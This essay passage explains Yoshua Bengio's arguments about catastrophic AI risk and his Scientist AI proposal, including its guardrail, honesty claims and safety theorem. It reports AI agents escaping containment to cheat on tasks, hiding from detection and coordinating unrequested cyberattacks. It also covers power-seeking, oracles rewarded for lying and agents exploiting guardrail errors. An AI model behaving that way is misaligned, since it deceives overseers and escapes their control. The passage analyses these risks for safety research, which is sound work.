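The middle factor is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. Someone fairly relaxed about the danger might give A a 50% chance, put B and C at 30% each, and be 95% sure that the defences would hold. The formula then gives 0.5 × 0.51 × 0.05, or about 1.3%. If the same person is only 50% sure of the defences, the result is about 13%. The formula treats B and C as independent, which they probably aren't, but that makes much less difference than the figure for defences. Two people can therefore agree about almost everything in Bengio's argument and still reach estimates that differ by a factor of ten, because they disagree about how well society would cope.

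According to Wiblin, Bengio put the chance of catastrophe at 20% in a 2023 interview. He has since stopped giving a number because, he says, there are no data to calculate it from. In 2026 he considers "even a 1% chance" of something going really badly unacceptable.

It isn't obvious that 1% is the right threshold. Delay would also do harm if advanced AI would cure diseases or prevent other disasters, and Wiblin said he would accept slightly more risk for that reason. But much of what Bengio told 80,000 Hours he wanted, such as a lot more safety research and stronger incentives for companies to serve the public good, would make sense at a wide range of probabilities. The threshold matters more for his demand that nobody build a dangerous system.

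### Objections and replies

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, does not share their alarm. He does not think today's AI systems pose catastrophic risks to humanity (Goldman, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix for AI's biggest risks*). In June 2023, LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, debated the issue in Toronto against Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark.

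Much of the disagreement is about how close such systems are. The sceptic in Bengio's FAQ argues that there is always another obstacle, using a mountain comparison that Bengio himself made in 2017 and had credited to LeCun when speaking to Ford. Bengio answers "Very true", but says that his concern doesn't depend on existing methods being enough. Companies are spending billions of dollars on the remaining problems, and some of that work may succeed. He also argues that a machine could be dangerous without matching people at everything. One that was good with language but very bad at robotics could still persuade or pay people to do things for it. Progress since 2023 on the abilities he listed as missing has strengthened this reply.

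LeCun also argues that the wish to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence, and that engineers would have no reason to build it in. Bengio answers that a machine could seek power without such an instinct, because power is useful for nearly any goal. Mitchell has doubted that a machine could be clever enough to outwit humanity yet misunderstand what people want. Bengio replies that it might understand what they want and still not do it, just as a company can understand the purpose of a law and look for a way around it.

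*Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (Bengio, 2026) describes incidents from the previous few months in which AI agents escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks and tried to avoid detection. Some agents coordinated cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. These incidents support the claim Bengio's argument depends on, that a system can break important rules as a means to an ordinary end. They don't refute LeCun's point about instincts, because an agent that escapes to get a better score is very different from one with a drive to rule the world.

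Other critics say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. *"Godfather" of AI calls out latest models for lying to users* reports that critics of effective altruism, a movement to which many of Bengio's funders belong, say it dwells on hypothetical scenarios and ignores bias and inaccuracy. Bengio had told Ford something similar in 2018.

He replies in the FAQ that nobody would treat the droughts climate change is already causing as a reason to ignore future sea-level rise. He adds that the same audits, tests and oversight would help with both kinds of harm, and that the publicity about extinction had done more for AI regulation than any earlier effort. The argument that both kinds of harm can be handled together is convincing for audits and incident reports, but less convincing for political attention, which is limited, as Bengio seems to accept. He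 told 80,000 Hours that talking about jobs and children is the way to interest the public, and that governments might then regulate to address those concerns but not the more serious dangers.

### His public roles, and a new worry

Bengio signed two open letters in the spring of 2023. One called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The other, a single sentence, put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence by about 100 experts, which some 30 countries support.

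In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit that develops safer AI away from commercial pressure. Fortune (2025) reported initial funding of $30 million from donors including the Future of Life Institute, which organised the Asilomar conference. By September 2026 the governments of Canada and Germany had given it 300 million Canadian dollars, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). LawZero's main project is Scientist AI.

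This work made him more hopeful. In January 2026 he told Goldman that he had felt "desperate" three years earlier, with no idea how to fix the problem, and that his optimism had since risen "by a big margin". He was now very confident that it was possible to build AI without hidden goals, though he admitted that few others who worry about catastrophe agreed.

By the autumn he sounded alarmed again. He told the news agency AFP that humanity was "losing control" of AI and needed safeguards like those for nuclear arms, and in November CBS News quoted him as saying "We're racing towards huge dangers". This is largely consistent with his optimism that a technical solution exists, because his alarm is about companies pressing ahead without one.

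He made that complaint most directly in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, in September 2026. He told the council that companies say they would slow down if they could, and replied, "They can." Under his proposal, developers would have to prove to independent experts that a system is safe to train as well as to release. They would also need a licence and liability insurance, and would have to report every security incident.

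The speech named three global threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. Concentration of power has become more important to him. He told 80,000 Hours in April that, because he now sees a technical solution to loss of control, "the next biggest risk is AI dictatorship". A perfectly obedient superhuman machine would be an excellent tool for a dictator. He had already told Conn in 2017 that AI might worsen the concentration of wealth and power.

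It also creates a difficulty for his proposals. In the FAQ he wanted to keep the code and parameters of the most powerful systems out of general circulation, which would leave fewer people in control of them. He suggested that neutral international organisations should develop these systems. In 2026 he described a coalition of perhaps ten governments, initially democratic ones, bound by a treaty that they could verify without trusting each other. Wiblin objected that such a coalition might oppress everyone outside it, or that one member might seize control. Bengio answered that the treaty would have to set out the members' commitments clearly and that the group should eventually include the whole world, but he didn't claim this was guaranteed to work.

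## Whether an AI should understand the world without acting in it

Bengio's proposal for safer AI goes back to an idea he mentioned at Asilomar and immediately set aside. On the slide after his list of missing abilities, he wrote that we could have an AI that understands the world but has no significant influence in it. "But practically we will want active AIs", he continued, and these would have to incorporate human values and possibly learn them.

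### Learning what people value

The one method named on the slide is inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that maximises a given reward, while the inverse method starts with behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. Suppose someone walks to work along a river every morning, although the main road is five minutes faster. The walk is a daily mistake if the reward counts only speed, but it makes sense if the reward also counts pleasant surroundings. A system that had inferred this could suggest a route in a city the walker has never visited.

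Inferring what people value from what they do is difficult because many rewards fit the same behaviour. The walker may only be avoiding traffic fumes. People also act out of habit or weakness, so a system that treated everything they do as a sign of what they value would learn their faults too.

Bengio wanted AI to learn values because people disagree about ethics. That is a good reason not to let one programmer write the rules, but a weaker reason to expect learning to resolve the disagreement. A system that observes people disagreeing learns only that they disagree, and somebody still has to decide how it should respond. The slide ends with an open question, "How will we train wise AI?"

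### Learning by acting

On his last slide, Bengio gave a different reason for building active systems, which was that a machine may have to act in order to understand. He wanted networks to separate the causal factors behind their data, but he conceded that "disentangling" was too vague a goal. He proposed that each factor should match an aspect of the world that an agent can control independently of the others. A child can move a cup without changing its colour, so position and colour are separate factors. He wrote that such factors can only be discovered by acting.

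The first experiments came two months later, from Bengio, Thomas and colleagues (2017), in *Independently Controllable Features*. (The Bengio who comes first in that list is Emmanuel, of McGill University; Yoshua was the last author.) They started with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers, called features, and then reconstructs the image from them. Good reconstruction doesn't make each feature meaningful, because a network can scramble the numbers and unscramble them again at no cost. So they paired each feature $f_k$ with a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and rewarded the pair when an action changed that feature and no other. Their measure, selectivity, is the average share of the total change that falls on one feature:

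$$\mathrm{sel}_k = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\Delta_k}{\Delta_1 + \dots + \Delta_n}\right]$$

Here $\Delta_k$ is the size of the change in feature $k$, $n$ is the number of features, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the results the action might have. If an action changes one feature by 0.8 and two others by 0.1 each, the selectivity of the first is 0.8. If it changes only the first, the selectivity is 1.

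In the first experiment, four actions moved a small square up, down, left or right. Two of the network's four features came to track the square's vertical position and the other two its horizontal position, although nobody had given it any coordinates. An autoencoder without the selectivity reward also reconstructed the images properly but did not learn position as separate features. The second experiment had eight actions, including a diagonal move and changes of colour, and again each feature learned to respond to a particular kind of action.

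These were toy worlds with a fixed set of objects. In a real scene the objects vary, and detectors for "red", "blue", "circle" and "square" cannot distinguish a red circle and a blue square from a red square and a blue circle. The 2017 team left this "binding problem" open. *Independently Controllable Factors*, an August 2017 follow-up, reports separating controllable factors with continuous embeddings, which describe each factor by a list of numbers. Some things, such as the sun, are beyond any agent's control. Bengio suggests on his slide that a machine could understand them by analogy, as if an imagined agent controlled them, but neither toy experiment tested that.

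### An AI that explains

Eight years after Asilomar, Bengio returned to the option he had set aside. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed Scientist AI, a system with one part that generates theories about the world and another that uses them to answer questions. They wanted it to speed up scientific research, check the actions that AI agents propose, and eventually help people build even smarter systems safely.

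*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions open to a system). It aims for as much intelligence as possible while limiting the other two.

The design depends on the difference between imitating people and explaining them. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio writes that a psychologist can study a sociopath without acting like one. He told 80,000 Hours that he could keep the kind of neural network and the raw data that developers already use for language models, but would change how they present the data and what they train the network to do.

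Software would first label each item in the data as either a fact or a "communication act", something that somebody said. Most text would go into the second category, with its source and date. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a record that the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The record is accurate even though the claim is false. Only direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs, mathematical proofs and the like would count as facts.

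Few of these facts would be about politics or psychology, and Bengio says they don't need to be. Their main purpose is to teach the network a form of sentence that means "X is true" rather than "someone said X". People could then use that form to ask about subjects on which the data contain only opinions.

The network would also have to explain why people said what they said. Whenever a source claims X, the network must treat "X is true" as a latent variable and give it a probability. A component called the Explainer proposes other latent variables, also written as ordinary sentences, such as "the speaker belongs to a group that shares this belief".

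### The flat-earth example

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose the system starts by giving a flat Earth a probability of 0.01. It estimates that a certain person would say the Earth is flat with probability 0.9 if it were true, and 0.3 if it were false. The person says so. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.009}{0.306} \approx 0.03.$$

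The statement roughly triples the probability but leaves it very low. Repetition is more of a problem, because if five people say the same thing and the system treats them as independent witnesses, the probability rises to about 71%.

Bengio answers that a better explanation is that these people form a group with shared false beliefs. Members of such a group would repeat the claim whether or not it was true, so the fifth statement adds almost no evidence to the first. Other evidence about the planet then lowers the probability much further. This answer depends heavily on the Explainer, because if it failed to propose the group, the same arithmetic would favour a popular falsehood.

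Wiblin pointed out that current models don't produce claims that the Earth is flat either. Bengio agreed about conspiracy theories but said prejudice was the stronger example, because most people share an error and the models reproduce it.

### Training on the past, and the guardrail

The training objective has a single best solution, the Bayesian posterior, which is the set of probabilities that follows from a prior and a fixed collection of past data. Developers must not reward or select a network for anything its answers cause in the world, a condition Bengio calls consequence invariance.

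Researchers had thought about question-answering "oracles" before, but Bengio says they assumed reinforcement learning was the only way to train one. An oracle rewarded for accurate predictions far into the future could earn more reward by lying now, if the lie led people to make the world easier to predict. A climate model has no such incentive, because its forecast doesn't depend on what people will do with it.

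A forecast can still affect what it predicts. If voters trust an AI completely, whichever candidate it names may win. The 2025 proposal was to make predictions about an imagined world in which the AI has no influence. In the 2026 version, the predictor instead estimates what would happen if a particular answer were public, and separate software determines whether to release that answer.

That software includes the guardrail, which uses the predictor to estimate how likely a specified harm is if the answer is released and if it is withheld. The guardrail compares the two probabilities by their log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. In another invented example, releasing an answer would raise the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.4%. The log-odds would rise by about 1.39, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 would withhold the answer. Bengio thinks society should set the threshold. The guardrail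 can also run the same check on each action that another company's AI agent proposes.

### What he reversed and what he kept

Around 2023, Bengio showed a group of reinforcement learning researchers a slide that read only "Reinforcement learning is evil". He objected to using reinforcement learning to build superintelligence, because rewarding a system for results in the world can give it goals that nobody chose. In 2017 he had listed model-based reinforcement learning among the things AI needed, and the experiments with the moving square had used selectivity as a reward.

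Bengio has kept more of that programme than the slide suggests. To learn practical skills, the Scientist AI would study records of what agents did and what happened next, then predict which action would achieve a goal. He likens this to model-based reinforcement learning. The important difference is that the records can come from anyone, and the system gets no reward for the results of its own actions.

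He also still expects a system that has learned causal mechanisms to cope better with new situations, because the laws of physics stay the same when appearances change. In 2017 the causal factors were unnamed numbers inside a network, whereas now they are sentences people can read.

The question of values has become narrower. "Torture is wrong" would enter the data as something somebody said, and Bengio and his co-authors don't promise that the system would find the moral truth. The guardrail needs only a description of a harm in ordinary language. If the description has several plausible meanings, the uncertainty makes a refusal more likely. This approach avoids much of the disagreement about ethics, since nearly everyone would count a mass poisoning as harm. It helps less with another harm in the 2026 paper, too much power in the hands of one actor, because people disagree about how much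 is too much.

### From predictor to agent

Critics used to object that anyone could turn such a predictor into an agent by asking which action would achieve a goal and then taking it. Since 2026 Bengio has planned to build an agent this way. The system would estimate the probability that an action achieves both the user's goal and a safety goal, and choose accordingly. So he has returned to his 2017 view that people will want active AIs.

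An agent trained separately from the guardrail might learn to exploit the guardrail's mistakes. Bengio proposes training both as one network, which would also estimate how reliable its own answers are, and keeping the agent from relying on answers the guardrail is unsure about. This is a reasonable plan for a developer who controls the whole system, but Bengio acknowledges that it would not stop someone from removing the guardrail on purpose. He looks to international agreements to address that risk.

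A second objection is that a machine learns best by running experiments, which a pure predictor can't do. Bengio's last slide at Asilomar made almost the same point. He now distinguishes making the best use of existing data, which requires no action, from choosing what to find out next. A good predictor can help with the second task by calculating an experiment's information gain, which is how much its result is expected to reduce uncertainty. An agent built on the predictor could then pick experiments that are both informative and harmless.

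This reply is convincing for chemistry, where people can review each experiment before anyone runs it, but less so for skills such as using an unfamiliar website, which may take thousands of small attempts to learn. Bengio would give the AI records of other agents' attempts, but someone has to build and run those agents first.

### Whether the stated belief is the real one

A network might contain the information that a bridge is unsafe and still answer as a typical engineer would. The problem of getting a network to report what it has worked out is called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes a truthful answer, which is correct, from an honest one, which reports the system's best guess. Rewarding correct answers may not produce honesty, because a system whose best guess is wrong would get more reward for a different answer.

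Bengio replies that the usual version of the problem assumes anonymous latent variables, so nobody knows where in the network to look. In his design the latent variables are sentences, and people can ask for the probability of each one. The sentences also contribute to the final prediction, so training penalises an explanation that doesn't support its conclusion. He admits that a network could still hold beliefs that it never states. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* claims only that the system may withhold knowledge but won't lie.

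Even that claim holds only if "X is true" keeps its meaning on subjects for which the data contain no verified facts. Bengio and colleagues treat this as an assumption and suggest ways to test it, such as checking whether paraphrases and translations of a statement receive the same probability. These tests should catch a system that interprets the phrase inconsistently, but they would be less likely to catch one that had consistently learned the wrong meaning, such as "most experts would say X".

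### What is proved

LawZero released the theory paper on 2 July 2026, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls its framework "a fundamental shift in the development of safe AI". The main theorem is more modest. It limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of a specified harm above a set limit even with the guardrail in place:

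$$\Pr(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R.$$

Suppose we sort all possible predictors into bands by how far their answers are from the Bayesian posterior. $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's parameters are still random. $C$ is the most that training can multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. The proof takes only a few lines. It would also hold if $C$ were a billion, but the limit would then be 100%, which is uninformative.

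The safety case therefore depends on both numbers being small, and neither can be computed directly in practice. The argument for a small $R$ is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical messages for each of 100 users for such harm to occur. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20{,}000}$.

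But errors in a neural network are rarely independent. A network that fails to recognise one kind of manipulation will probably miss it in thousands of conversations. The theorem does not assume independence, but according to the paper's appendix, dangerous predictors could be much less rare if the harmful errors hardly affected the training objective. The argument for a small $C$, which is plausible but not a proof, is that training with consequence invariance does not favour dangerous predictors.

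The 2026 theorem also assumes that the ideal predictor is itself safe with the guardrail in place. Many individually acceptable answers could still add up to harm. The theorem measures risk by the probabilities that the data support, so it may miss a real hazard. It doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents built on the predictor. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that similar mathematics works for agents, and spoke of safety on the scale of 99.999% against deceptive behaviour, but the theorem establishes neither claim.

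### Tests, time and money

The theory paper reports no experiments, and it sets requirements for the labelling software but gives no algorithm. An experiment on LawZero's research page found that language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity, often with perfect accuracy. This result raises the possibility that models could detect when they are in training, but the experiment didn't test Scientist AI.

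In April Bengio described two tests of the new method. One is to train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size, trained on the same data. The other is to continue training a larger existing model with the new objective and measure whether deception declines. The second is much cheaper, but it lacks the mathematical guarantee, which requires training from scratch. His team had already found that most of the open models they tried did worse on standard benchmarks after a little further training on any data, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to those benchmarks. That makes it hard to show that the new method doesn't reduce ability.

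Critics also doubt that the work can be ready in time, according to Wiblin's summary of the interview. LawZero had about 40 staff in July 2026 (Patriquin, 2026, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*). Bengio expects training to cost about as much as training an ordinary model of the same size. A guardrail as capable as the agent it checks would roughly double the computing bill, though he thinks a smaller, specialised one might be enough. A full-scale system trained from scratch would cost billions of dollars, which he hopes companies or governments will pay once they have seen a smaller one work.

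Wiblin argued for improving current methods instead. If patching the worst faults cuts the chance of disaster from 50% to 10%, it reduces the risk four times as much as removing the last 10% would. Bengio answered that the world should do both, at a fraction of what companies already spend. His answer is fair on money but less so on time, because his strongest guarantees require the slowest and most expensive version. He would therefore start by retraining an existing model as a guardrail. He thinks this would "probably" be fine, even though the theorem wouldn't apply to it.
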